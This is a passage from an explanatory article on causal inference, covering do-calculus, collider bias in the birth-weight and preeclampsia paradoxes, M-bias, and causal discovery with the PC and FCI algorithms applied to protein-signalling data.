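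Rule 1 applies ordinary d-separation to the graph after an intervention. In rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z removes every effect of Z and leaves only the back-door paths. If W and X block those paths, observing Z and setting Z give the same prediction for Y. Rule 3 covers actions that have no effect on Y. *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus* (Tucci, 2013) gives self-contained proofs of all three rules.

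In the kidney stone example, rule 2 justifies P(success | do(operation), size) = P(success | operation, size). Removing the arrow from operation to success leaves only the path operation ← size → success, and conditioning on size blocks it. Rule 3 gives P(size | do(operation)) = P(size), because without the arrow into operation, the only path from operation to size runs through success, a collider that we have not conditioned on. Together, these results give the adjustment formula.

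The rules can also succeed where no adjustment set is available. Suppose nobody recorded health consciousness, exercise or diet, but researchers did record gum disease. In Shalizi's graph, brushing affects the heart only through gum disease. No back-door path from brushing to gum disease is open, so rule 2 gives the effect of brushing on gum disease directly from the data. Holding brushing fixed blocks the back-door paths from gum disease to heart disease, which gives the second effect. With b for brushing, g for gum disease and h for heart disease, combining the two gives

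P(h | do(b)) = Σ_g P(g | b) Σ_b′ P(h | g, b′) P(b′),

where b′ runs over all levels of brushing. This is the *front-door* formula, and it would fail if health-conscious people also avoided gum disease in some other way, such as by seeing a dentist more often.

According to Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), Huang and Valtorta and, independently, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that the rules are complete. This means that if the rules can't remove every do from an expression, no method can calculate the effect from the graph and the observed distribution alone. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) sets out an algorithm that either returns a formula or reports failure.

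### How strong a hidden common cause would have to be

Factors other than stone size may also have influenced which operation surgeons chose. Bottou's essay suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice and the result. Patients' frailty could also have affected both. If surgeons spared frail patients the strain of open surgery, and these patients had worse results under either operation, open surgery would look better than it was. In the graph, frailty would open a second back-door path that adjusting for stone size does not block.

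Suppose that among patients with stones of the same size, frailty lowers the chance of success by γ under both operations, and that the proportion of frail patients is higher by δ in the keyhole group. The keyhole group's success rate is then lower by γ × δ for this reason alone, so

true advantage of surgery = 5.4 points − γ × δ.

Frailty reverses the result if γ × δ exceeds 5.4 points.

| Frailty lowers success by | Gap in frailty needed to cancel surgery's lead | Frail keyhole patients, if 10% of surgery patients are frail |
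|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 54 points | 64% |
| 20 points | 27 points | 37% |
| 30 points | 18 points | 28% |
| 40 points | 13 points | 23% |

For comparison, a large stone lowers the success rate by about 19 percentage points, and large stones were 52 points more common among surgery patients. Multiplying these gives 9.9 points, which is how much the difference between the treatments changed when size was held fixed. Frailty would therefore need a little over half the influence of stone size, in the opposite direction. That seems unlikely if the surgeons hardly considered frailty, but not if they routinely took it into account.

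Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, worries that people who learn about the paradox may dismiss every causal claim from observational data, since some unknown factor could always reverse it. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues had answered this in 1959 by showing that a hidden factor can fully account for a risk ratio only if it is more common in the higher-risk group by at least that ratio. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a hidden cause would have had to be at least nine times as common among smokers. After adjustment for stone size, the keyhole operation failed 1.32 times as often as surgery, so frailty would meet Cornfield's minimum if it were only about a third more common among keyhole patients for at least one size of stone.

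Other errors may have biased the comparison against surgery. "Large" covers a range of sizes, and surgeons probably sent the largest stones to open surgery, so the large stones in that group may have been harder to treat. If so, adjusting for a finer measure of size would increase surgery's lead.

The lead could also be due to chance, since a 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 1 point in favour of the keyhole operation to 12 points in favour of surgery. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery for surgical treatment of patients*, pooled later comparisons for staghorn stones, which are large and branched. The keyhole operation cleared the stones in fewer patients at first, but the final clearance rates did not differ significantly, and the keyhole operation had fewer complications.

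## Adjusting for the wrong variable: smoking, birth weight and infant deaths

Adjusting for stone size made sense because size influenced which operation a patient had. Birth weight is different because it depends partly on whether the mother smoked during pregnancy. In 1971, Jacob Yerushalmy, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared babies of similar weight and came to doubt that smoking harms the developing fetus.

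Yerushalmy had data on about 13,000 babies born near San Francisco in the 1960s. Smokers were about twice as likely as nonsmokers to have a baby lighter than 2,500 grams, the usual threshold for low birth weight. Low-weight babies were 22 times as likely as heavier ones to die within a month. Yet among low-weight babies, 114 per 1,000 died if the mother smoked and 218 per 1,000 if she did not. Downey, in *Causation, Collision, and Confusion*, adds that smokers' low-weight babies had about half the rate of birth defects, 72 per 1,000 compared with 147.

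Smokers had low-weight babies twice as often as nonsmokers, but their low-weight babies died half as often, so the overall death rates were almost equal. Among white mothers, the rates were 11.3 per 1,000 for smokers and 11.0 for nonsmokers. But that comparison included only about 110 deaths, too few to rule out moderate harm from smoking. A British study, *Cigarette smoking in pregnancy* (1972), found that smoking raised deaths late in pregnancy and soon after birth by 28%. Mothers who changed their smoking habit by the end of the fourth month had the risk associated with their new habit, which suggests that smoking itself caused the harm.

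US records for 1991, which cover about three million births with known smoking status and birth weight, leave little doubt that infant mortality was higher overall among smokers' babies than among nonsmokers'. Among low-weight babies the difference is reversed, as in Yerushalmy's data, but the reversal is smaller.

| US births, 1991 | Smokers | Nonsmokers |
|---|---|---|
| Babies under 2,500 g | 11.4% | 6.4% |
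| Deaths in the first year per 1,000, all babies | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| Deaths per 1,000, babies under 2,500 g | 60 | 75 |
| Deaths per 1,000, heavier babies | 5.7 | 3.1 |

### Why a baby is light

In 2006, the epidemiologists Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán used these 1991 records to explain the reversal without assuming that smoking is protective. Low birth weight usually has a cause, such as the mother's smoking or a birth defect, which is far more dangerous than smoking. If the mother of a light baby smoked, her smoking may well explain the low weight, so a birth defect or another serious problem is less likely than if she hadn't smoked.

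With a birth defect standing for all the other serious causes, the graph has five arrows:

smoking → weight, smoking → death, weight → death, defect → weight, defect → death.

Birth weight is a collider on the path smoking → weight ← defect → death, so comparing babies of equal weight opens that path and makes smoking a sign that the baby has no defect. The comparison also leaves out any harm smoking does by making babies lighter. Both errors make smoking look safer than it is. The back-door criterion rules out adjusting for birth weight because it is a descendant of smoking.

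Yerushalmy's data allow a test of this explanation. Short mothers were twice as likely as tall ones to have low-weight babies, but their low-weight babies had a 49% lower death rate and a 34% lower rate of birth defects than those of tall mothers. Yerushalmy noticed the "remarkable parallelism" with smoking and thought it made a biological explanation more reasonable. Downey draws the opposite conclusion, and the case for it is strong, because a mother's shortness is a fairly harmless cause of low birth weight and is unlikely to prevent birth defects. If a mother's height has no effect on her baby's survival, the whole 49% difference comes from selecting babies by weight. Babies born at high altitude show a similar pattern.

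The epidemiologists Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith preferred a biological explanation to the graphical one. In their account, random genetic accidents around conception make some babies both light and very ill. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, reply that this is almost the same explanation, since such accidents are one example of a hidden common cause of low weight and death. But they agree with the critics that a graph can't establish whether the hidden cause exists or is strong enough.

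### A reversal when smoking harms every baby

An invented example shows that the hidden cause need not be common. Among 100,000 babies of smokers and 100,000 babies of nonsmokers, 1% of each group have a serious defect. Smoking raises the chance of low birth weight from 5% to 10% for babies without a defect, and from 50% to 60% for babies with one. It also raises the risk of death for babies of low or normal weight, with or without a defect.

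| | Nonsmokers' babies | Deaths | Smokers' babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, no defect | 4,950 | 99 (2%) | 9,900 | 297 (3%) |
| Light, defect | 500 | 250 (50%) | 600 | 330 (55%) |
| Heavier, no defect | 94,050 | 188 (0.2%) | 89,100 | 267 (0.3%) |
| Heavier, defect | 500 | 100 (20%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |
| All light babies | 5,450 | 349 (6.4%) | 10,500 | 627 (6.0%) |
| All babies | 100,000 | 637 (0.6%) | 100,000 | 994 (1.0%) |

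Smokers' babies do worse in each of the first four rows and in the total, but better among light babies as a group. Smoking and defects are independent in the whole population, but among light babies, 9.2% of nonsmokers' babies have a defect, compared with 5.7% of smokers'. If the light babies of smokers had defects as often as those of nonsmokers, 7.8% of them would have died instead of 6.0%.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, give an exact formula for the association that selection creates between two independent causes. Let p₀₀ be the chance of low weight with neither cause, p₁₀ with smoking only, p₀₁ with a defect only and p₁₁ with both. Among light babies, the odds of a defect for smokers' babies divided by the odds for nonsmokers' babies are

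(p₀₀ × p₁₁) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.6.

A ratio of 1 would mean no association, which happens when the effects of the two causes multiply. Here, smoking would have to double the chance of low weight for babies with a defect too, from 50% to 100%. If the combined effect were larger than the product of the separate effects, the ratio would exceed 1, and defects would be more common among light babies whose mothers smoked than among other light babies. So conditioning on a collider doesn't always make its causes negatively associated.

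The same formula also applies to *selection bias*, in which the conditioning happens before the analysis starts. In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson considered diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder, each of which can lead to hospital admission. Even if the two diseases are independent in the general population, they may be associated among hospital patients, in either direction, depending on how patients are admitted.

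### Removing the recorded defects

If birth defects cause the reversal, it should shrink among babies without them. Downey tested this in the 1991 data by excluding every baby with a recorded defect or no information about defects. Among the remaining babies between 1,000 and 2,500 grams, smokers' babies died slightly more often than nonsmokers' babies, at 21.3 per 1,000 compared with 19.7.

That result isn't directly comparable with the original 60 and 75 per 1,000, which include babies under 1,000 grams. Downey's breakdown into 250-gram bands, which starts at 1,000 grams, gives a fairer comparison. Before the exclusion, smokers' babies had the lower death rate in all four bands from 1,000 to 2,000 grams. After it, they had the lower rate only in the two bands from 1,250 to 1,750 grams, where the gaps had narrowed from about 10% to 7% and from 9% to 4%. Each of those two bands has perhaps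 10,000 to 15,000 babies, so the remaining gaps could easily be due to chance. They could also come from other hidden causes of low weight, such as infections, or from unrecorded defects.

Downey then repeated the comparison with births from 2018, when only 6% of mothers reported smoking. Smokers' babies had a higher death rate in every band from 1,000 to 4,750 grams, even without excluding birth defects, and Downey concludes that the paradox has disappeared. But it persists for babies under 2,500 grams taken together, the group in which most of the deaths occur. Their death rate was still slightly lower if their mothers smoked, at 43.2 per 1,000 compared with 45.1. The bands omit babies under 1,000 grams, and Downey's figures imply that these babies accounted for about two-thirds of the deaths under 2,500 grams. Either a larger share of nonsmokers' low-weight babies weighed under 1,000 grams,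 or babies that small still died less often if their mothers smoked.

### Preeclampsia and early birth

A similar paradox involving preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that causes high blood pressure, has been harder to remove. Babies of mothers with preeclampsia are more likely to die than other babies, but among babies born early they appear *less* likely to die. Early birth has the same role here as low birth weight has in the smoking example. Preeclampsia is one cause of early birth, and some of the other causes may be worse for the baby.

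Loh and Ananth (2025), in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, analysed 203,990 births in US hospitals. About 38% of mothers with preeclampsia gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 10% of other mothers. Overall, preeclampsia multiplied the risk of stillbirth or infant death in the first month by about 1.56. They estimated the part of this effect that doesn't pass through early birth by comparing the two groups as if both gave birth early equally often. The risk ratio was 0.60, so apart from causing early births, preeclampsia seemed to prevent 40% of these deaths.

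They suspected three conditions that can lead to both early birth and death: a placenta that separates too soon, poor growth in the womb, and infection of the membranes around the fetus. Adjusting for these conditions changed the risk ratio to 0.64 with one method and 0.53 with another, so the paradox remained. Some researchers have proposed that stress from preeclampsia makes the fetus's lungs mature faster, which would make part of the protection real, but others dispute this.

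Loh and Ananth calculated that a hidden common cause would need a strong effect on survival to account for the result. Suppose a hidden condition affects 10% of the babies of mothers without preeclampsia and 2% of comparable babies of mothers with it. Under the simplest version of their formula, the condition would have to multiply the risk of death by 11 to bring the ratio from 0.60 up to 1. A severe birth defect could have an effect that large. The study therefore shows that the three recorded conditions are not the main hidden cause, but it does not rule out another condition.

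### Deaths per birth and deaths per fetus

Other researchers think the paradox comes from dividing by the wrong number. The death rate among babies born at 28 weeks normally means deaths per 1,000 births in that week. But every fetus still in the womb at 28 weeks could also have been born or died then, so these researchers think the deaths should be divided by a number that includes them too.

Joseph (2019), in *Towards a unified perinatal theory*, compared the two methods on 47.6 million US births. Among single babies of mothers without high blood pressure or diabetes, 52,454 were born at 28 weeks, and 9,390 of those were stillborn or died within a month. That is 179 deaths per 1,000 births but 0.23 per 1,000 fetuses, because almost 41 million pregnancies were still under way. Babies of mothers with high blood pressure had a lower death rate per birth than this low-risk group in the early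 weeks and a higher one later, but their death rate per fetus was higher in every week.

The two rates are connected by a simple equation:

deaths per birth = deaths per fetus ÷ births per fetus.

Suppose high blood pressure doubles the deaths per fetus in a given week of pregnancy but triples the births per fetus, partly because doctors deliver babies early to protect them. Deaths per birth then fall by a third, although twice as many fetuses die.

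Joseph, Razaz and colleagues (2017), in *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, report that counting fetuses removes the reversal for smoking too. They still consider the usual rate useful for prognosis. A doctor can tell a mother with preeclampsia that her 2,000-gram baby has a relatively good outlook, but not that preeclampsia improved it.

This view shares some ground with the collider explanation, since both reject the comparison among early or light babies as a measure of what smoking does, and counting fetuses avoids conditioning on when the baby was born. But counting fetuses can't separate the harm of being born early from any other harm. A condition that only made births happen earlier would also raise deaths per fetus in the early weeks. Loh and Ananth point out that nobody has yet worked out how to divide an effect into its parts using these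 rates, so researchers who want to know how preeclampsia kills still have to deal with the hidden common cause.

### How large the bias can be

Smoking and birth defects both have strong effects on birth weight, and defects have a very strong effect on survival. Where the effects are weaker, conditioning on a collider may hardly matter. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, describe an upper limit for cases like this one, where the exposure affects the collider and a hidden cause affects both the collider and the outcome. If the hidden cause multiplies the chance of the collider by r and the risk of the outcome by s, whether or not a person is exposed, selection can distort the exposure's risk ratio by at most a factor of

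[r × s / (r + s − 1)]².

The limit is 1.8 when r and s are both 2, 3.2 when both are 3, and 5.2 when both are 4. If either is 1, there is no bias, because the hidden cause no longer connects the collider with the outcome.

The actual distortion is often far below the limit, which does not depend on how common the hidden cause is. In the invented example, a version of the formula that allows r and s to differ between smokers and nonsmokers gives a limit above 30. Because defects are rare, however, the risk ratio among light babies is too low by a factor of only about 1.3. Banack and colleagues stress that a rare hidden cause usually produces little bias even when its effects are strong. The bias tends to be largest when the exposure and the outcome both affect the collider directly, and it can then be as large as ordinary confounding.

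The size of collider bias is disputed in research on body weight. Among people who already have certain diseases, obese patients sometimes seem to survive longer than others. Studying only patients could explain this, since a patient who isn't obese is more likely to have become ill for another reason, such as smoking. But *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*, a review, describes a mathematical analysis by Sperrin and colleagues that found the bias too small to explain the large differences in published studies. *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox* reaches a similar conclusion about prostate cancer. Body mass index is only weakly associated with getting localised prostate cancer, with an odds ratio of about 0.92. In simulations with that value, selecting patients created a correlation of less than 0.02 between body mass index and a hidden cause of the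 disease, even when the hidden cause had a large effect. Researchers who find a collider in a graph therefore have reason to calculate the bias, because something else may explain the result.

### Seat belts and the M-shaped graph

Birth weight comes after smoking, so a rule against adjusting for anything that follows the exposure would have prevented Yerushalmy's mistake. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum went further and recommended adjusting for every available variable that precedes the exposure. They reasoned that randomised trials balance all such variables between the groups, and that researchers should try to do the same in observational studies. Pearl and others objected that some of these variables are colliders.

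Their best-known example concerns whether smoking causes lung cancer. Rubin had included seat-belt use among the variables to adjust for. Pearl suggested that people's attitudes to social norms might affect both whether they smoke and whether they wear seat belts, while their attitudes to health and safety might affect both seat-belt use and lung cancer:

smoking ← attitude to norms → seat belts ← attitude to health → lung cancer.

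The path forms the letter M when drawn with the two attitudes at the top, so the error from adjusting for the variable in the middle is called *M-bias*. If nobody measures the attitudes, and this is the only path besides smoking's own effect, the unadjusted comparison of smokers with nonsmokers is correct, and adjusting for seat-belt use makes it wrong.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated how wrong. They assumed linear relationships, put every variable on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and let the exposure have no effect at all. If a, b, c and d are the strengths of the four arrows from left to right, adjusting produces a false effect of

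−abcd / (1 − a²b²).

| Strength of each arrow | False effect after adjusting |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.002 |
| 0.3 | −0.008 |
| 0.5 | −0.067 |
| 0.7 | −0.32 |

M-bias depends on the product of four arrow strengths, each below 1, so it is tiny unless all four arrows are strong. Ordinary confounding needs only two arrows. If the middle variable also affects the exposure and the outcome directly, and all six arrows have a strength of 0.2, adjusting for the middle variable changes the false effect from 0.056 to −0.002.

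Rubin thought exact M-shapes were rare and compared them to "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its point". Ding and Miratrix agree that the seat-belt example probably isn't one. Income and family background are likely to influence both attitudes, and a person's attitude to health surely affects the decision to smoke. Either influence creates confounding, which adjusting for seat-belt use can partly remove because seat-belt use is a rough measure of the hidden attitudes. If the correlation between the attitudes is 0.2 and every arrow also has strength 0.2, adjusting reduces the false effect from 0.008 to about 0.006. Pearl had conceded that the attitudes might not be independent, but still advised caution.

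Ding and Miratrix also report that when the middle variable is a confounder as well as a collider, and all six arrows are equally strong, adjusting gives the smaller bias over 75% of the possible range of strengths. That figure is weak support, since nothing suggests that real strengths are spread evenly over the range. Their argument from the number of arrows is better, but it depends on the relationships being roughly linear. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case with two hidden coins, where the middle variable records only whether the coins differ. One coin strongly affects who gets the treatment, and the other determines whether the treatment helps or harms. The treatment raises the chance of the outcome by 16 percentage points on average, but adjusting for the middle variable reduces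 the estimate to 6 points.

Such cases seem to be unusual. Banack and colleagues cite work in which Flanders and Ye found that M-bias is typically under 5%, but rises to 10–25% when causes interact or the variables are very common. Pearl was right that a variable isn't safe to adjust for just because it comes before the exposure. But researchers who are unsure of the graph will usually do little harm by following Rubin's rule, and they tend to do more harm by leaving out a real confounder.

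Researchers can also create M-bias by choosing whom to study, and adjusting for the middle variable later cannot undo it. Gorbach and colleagues describe a study of whether very early birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. The study included only children of mothers without diabetes. The mother's social and economic circumstances may affect both her own diabetes and an early birth, and her genes may affect both her diabetes and the child's. The restriction can therefore create an association between early birth and the child's diabetes through those two hidden causes.

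As a compromise that doesn't require knowing the whole graph, the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed adjusting for every variable that causes the exposure, the outcome or both. Under this rule a researcher would leave out seat-belt use, which causes neither smoking nor lung cancer, and would adjust for the two attitudes if anyone had measured them. Since nobody has, Ding and Miratrix would still adjust for seat-belt use as a stand-in, provided the attitudes are correlated strongly enough that doing so removes more confounding bias than it adds in new bias.

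## Inferring causes from independence tests: a protein signalling network in human cells

The causal graphs for kidney stones and birth weight came from background knowledge. In some fields nobody knows the graph, and researchers try to learn it from data. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs and colleagues (2005) did this for 11 molecules that carry signals inside human immune cells. Their program found most of the connections biologists had worked out over two decades, but it needed data from cells the researchers had disturbed with chemicals.

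### Eleven molecules in thousands of cells

When something activates a T cell, a type of white blood cell, molecules inside it switch one another on and off, often by attaching phosphate groups. Sachs and colleagues stimulated human T cells and stopped all reactions after 15 minutes. They then recorded the levels of two lipids and nine proteins with phosphate attached, using flow cytometry, which measures the brightness of fluorescent antibodies in one cell at a time. They repeated this under nine conditions: two stimulated the cells only generally, and seven involved a chemical that activates or inhibits a particular molecule.

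The full analysis used 5,400 cells, each a separate observation. When the researchers cut the data to 420 cells, the program's accuracy fell by 11 arrows. It fell by another five when they replaced the 420 cells with 420 averages over groups of cells, which is what older laboratory methods would have measured.

The program scored whole graphs instead of testing independences one at a time. A graph scored high if it predicted the measurements closely with few arrows. Eleven variables allow about 3 × 10²² directed acyclic graphs, so the program searched by changing one arrow at a time and keeping changes that raised the score. The researchers then averaged 500 high-scoring graphs and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them.

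This left 17 arrows. Fifteen matched well-established connections, though one of these pointed the wrong way, and the program missed three other established connections. This is far better than chance, since 17 arrows drawn at random from the 110 possible among 11 molecules would match about three of the 18 established ones.

The researchers counted the remaining two arrows as "reported" because they found an earlier paper supporting each, one on rat heart cells and one on colon cancer cells. One paper is a low standard for proteins that so many laboratories study, so the researchers tested one of the arrows, from the protein Erk to the protein Akt. None of the nine conditions had acted directly on Erk. According to the graph, reducing Erk would reduce active Akt but leave the protein PKA unchanged, even though Erk and PKA were correlated. The researchers used short pieces of RNA to block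 production of one form of Erk. Akt activity fell (p < 0.0001), with no clear change in PKA (p = 0.28). Blocking a second form of Erk did not affect Akt. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers predicted the result of an intervention, but it concerns only one arrow.

Most pairs of molecules were correlated, but the graph needed only 17 arrows because some molecules screen off others. Raf activates Mek, which activates Erk, and the program drew no arrow from Raf to Erk because Mek accounts for their correlation. It did draw an arrow from PKC to Mek, although PKC is known to act on Mek through Raf. The measured Raf did not screen off PKC from Mek because the antibody detected phosphate at only one site on Raf, and PKC influences Mek through two other sites.

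All three missed arrows run from PLC-γ, PIP2 or PIP3 to one of the other eight molecules. The finished graph has no arrow between these two groups, so it wrongly implies that changing PLC-γ would have no effect on PKC. Sachs and colleagues attribute the missed arrows to feedback loops, which a graph without cycles cannot represent. The 85% threshold, which *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* calls arbitrary, may also have contributed.

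### Graphs that no observation can separate

Sachs and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,200 cells that had received no specific perturbation. The program found ten links but could not determine the direction of any of them. Eight of these links were already known, and the program missed ten other known links. The smaller sample may explain some of the missing links, but the program might not have been able to determine the directions even with more cells of the same kind.

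Suppose the data contained only Raf, Mek and Erk. For the chain Raf → Mek → Erk, the factorisation is

P(Raf) P(Mek | Raf) P(Erk | Mek) = P(Raf, Mek) P(Mek, Erk) / P(Mek).

The right-hand side is symmetric in Raf and Erk. The common cause Raf ← Mek → Erk and the reversed chain give the same expression. Every distribution that fits one of these three graphs therefore fits the other two, and the only independence they imply is Raf ⟂ Erk | Mek. The collider Raf → Mek ← Erk instead implies that Raf and Erk are independent, though they generally become dependent after conditioning on Mek.

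A *Markov equivalence class* is the set of all directed acyclic graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that its members have the same links and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes aren't linked. One diagram can represent the whole class, with an arrow for each link that has the same direction in every member and a plain line for each link that doesn't. A chain of 50 variables without colliders belongs to a class of 50 graphs, one for each variable at which the arrows could start. If every pair among n variables is linked, the class has n! members, one for each causal order.

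An intervention can distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class. Inhibiting only Mek should change Erk but not Raf under the chain Raf → Mek → Erk, Raf but not Erk under the reversed chain, and both if Mek is their common cause. One of the nine conditions included a Mek inhibitor. The program found the direction from Raf to Mek even though no chemical acted directly on Raf. Sachs and colleagues explain that because all the arrows belong to one graph, settling the direction of some can determine the direction of others.

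### The PC algorithm on four variables

The two main ways to learn a graph are to score whole graphs and to build one from the results of independence tests. The best-known algorithm of the second kind is the *PC algorithm*, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991 and named after their first names. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) illustrates it with a graph of four variables.

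The coins and the bell can form a graph of the same shape. Each evening someone flips two fair coins. A bell usually rings if either shows heads, and a neighbour reports whether it rang, sometimes wrongly. The true graph has an arrow from each coin to the bell and one from the bell to the report. The algorithm starts with only a table of results.

1. Link every pair of variables, which gives six links.
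2. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent. The coins are, so their link goes.
3. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent given a third variable linked to one of them. Each coin is independent of the report given the bell, so two more links go. Then try pairs of variables, then larger sets. Here nothing more goes, and each coin and the report remain linked to the bell.
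4. Find every pair without a link whose members both have a link to some third variable. If that variable was not in the set that made the pair independent, it is a collider. The coins were independent without holding the bell fixed, so both arrows point into the bell.
5. Work out which other directions follow. An arrow from the report to the bell would make the bell a collider between each coin and the report. But holding the bell fixed made them independent, so the arrow must run from the bell to the report.

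In this example the class has only one member, and the algorithm recovers every arrow. In general, step 5 applies a few such rules until none adds a direction, and some plain lines remain.

The method relies on the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, which together imply that two variables have no arrow between them exactly when they are independent given some set of the other variables. A perfectly reliable bell would violate faithfulness, because the two coins would determine whether it rang. The bell and the report would then be independent given both coins, and the algorithm would delete the true link between them.

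### When common causes may be hidden

The PC algorithm also assumes causal sufficiency, so a hidden common cause can make its output wrong. The *Fast Causal Inference* (FCI) algorithm drops this assumption. It begins in much the same way but marks each end of a link separately. On a link between A and B, an arrowhead at B means that B does not cause A, a tail at B means that B causes A, and a circle at B means that the independences do not determine whether B causes A. Arrowheads at both ends mean that neither variable causes the other and that they share a hidden common cause.

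In Papineau's example, anxiety and body weight are each correlated with blood pressure but not with each other. The PC algorithm would draw arrows from both into blood pressure. FCI would draw arrowheads at blood pressure and circles at the other ends. The arrowheads mean that blood pressure causes neither anxiety nor weight, and the circles leave open whether, for example, anxiety raises blood pressure or a hidden factor, such as social class, affects both.

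FCI can still establish some causes. If a hidden common cause affected both the bell and the report, the bell would be a collider between the coins and that hidden cause. Holding the bell fixed would then create an association between the coins and the report. In fact, holding the bell fixed removes the association, so FCI keeps the arrow from the bell to the report.

It can also show that a hidden common cause exists. Suppose that among four variables A, B, C and D, the only associated pairs are A and B, B and C, and C and D. A and C are independent when B is not held fixed, so B is a collider, and the link between B and C has an arrowhead at B. B and D are likewise independent when C is not held fixed, so the link also has an arrowhead at C. B and C therefore share a hidden cause. Such conclusions are attractive where experiments are impossible. *Causal evidence for the primordiality of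 colours in trans-Neptunian objects*, for example, applies FCI to icy bodies beyond Neptune.

But FCI considers more conditioning sets than the PC algorithm, and Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, point out that every extra set is another chance to delete a true link by mistake. If each test detects a real dependence 95% of the time, and ten such tests err independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them misses it and deletes the link. Ramsey and colleagues propose a version that makes fewer, better-chosen tests. They also tried a simple method that never reports two-headed arrows. In simulations it was often as accurate as the more elaborate ones, evidently because the benefit of avoiding unnecessary tests roughly offset the harm of ignoring hidden causes.

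### Testing whether two variables are independent

All of these steps assume that someone can tell whether two variables are independent given others. The most common test for continuous measurements uses the *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between X and Y after removing what a straight-line relationship with Z predicts. With r for an ordinary correlation and a single Z, it is

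r(XY·Z) = (r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)) / √[(1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)].

If the variables have a joint normal distribution, this is zero exactly when X ⟂ Y | Z. With n observations and k variables held fixed, the usual test rejects independence at the 5% level if

√(n − k − 3) × |artanh r(XY·Z)| > 1.96.

With one variable held fixed, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.03 to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,400 cells, and about 0.10 in a sample of 420. The PC algorithm treats any weaker correlation as independence and deletes the link, so it tends to draw fewer links from small samples, whatever the true graph is.

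Like ordinary correlation, partial correlation can miss curved relationships, such as Y = X² when X is symmetric around zero. One remedy is to sort the values into categories and count the cases in each. Some analyses of the Sachs data, including *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data*, classify each molecule's level as low, medium or high. But with three categories per molecule, holding six molecules fixed splits 5,400 cells into 729 groups of about seven cells each, too few to reveal a weak dependence.

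*Kernel tests* leave the measurements unchanged and compare many nonlinear functions of X and Y at once, after removing what Z predicts. According to Averin and colleagues, the standard version's running time grows with the cube of the sample size, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long.

A *permutation test* estimates how large an association chance can produce by shuffling the data, so it needs no formula. To test whether X and Y are independent, one shuffles the values of Y among the cases many times and counts how often the association is as strong as in the original data. To test independence given Z, one must shuffle only among cases with the same Z. This works if Z is a category, but if Z is continuous, no two cases share the same value. Shuffling among cases with similar values leaves small differences in Z, which can make X and Y look dependent given Z when they aren't.

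Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this problem has no complete solution. Suppose a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time, whatever continuous distribution the variables have. Then it also rejects at most 5% of the time when X and Y are dependent given Z, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. Such a test is no better at detecting dependence than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

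To see roughly why, suppose X and Y are strongly dependent given Z, and we replace the digits of each value of Z from the tenth decimal place onwards with digits that encode X. The exact value of the new Z determines X, so Y adds no information about X, and X ⟂ Y | Z is now true, although the data look almost the same. A test that checked the tenth decimal place would detect this change, but the digits could start later or use a different code. A test that never wrongly rejects independence in such altered data can't reject it in the original data either.

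The theorem doesn't apply if Z takes only a few values, since researchers can then test separately at each value. It also doesn't apply if they know exactly how the distribution of X depends on Z, as in an experiment that assigns X by a known rule. Otherwise, they have to assume something about the distribution, usually that X and Y change fairly smoothly with Z.

Shah and Peters designed a test that makes such an assumption easier to judge. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z by any regression method, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case, and checks whether the products average zero. The test is valid in large samples if the product of the two methods' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. Statisticians have much more experience judging whether a regression predicts well than judging a whole joint distribution. But the test cannot detect a dependence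 that is positive at some values of Z and equally negative at others, because the products still average zero.

### How one wrong test spreads

*Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, a tutorial, warns that one incorrect test can affect the whole graph. For example, suppose the bell fails to ring one time in ten when it should, the neighbour is wrong 30% of the time, and the data cover 50 evenings. A test at the 5% level then detects the association between the bell and the report nearly four times in five, but misses the weaker association between each coin and the report about three times in four.

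If the test misses it for both coins, the algorithm deletes those two links in step 2 instead of step 3. The remaining links are still correct, but the algorithm has recorded that each coin is independent of the report without holding the bell fixed. In step 4 it therefore treats the bell as a collider between them and draws an arrow from the report to the bell, which wrongly implies that the neighbour's report causes the bell to ring.

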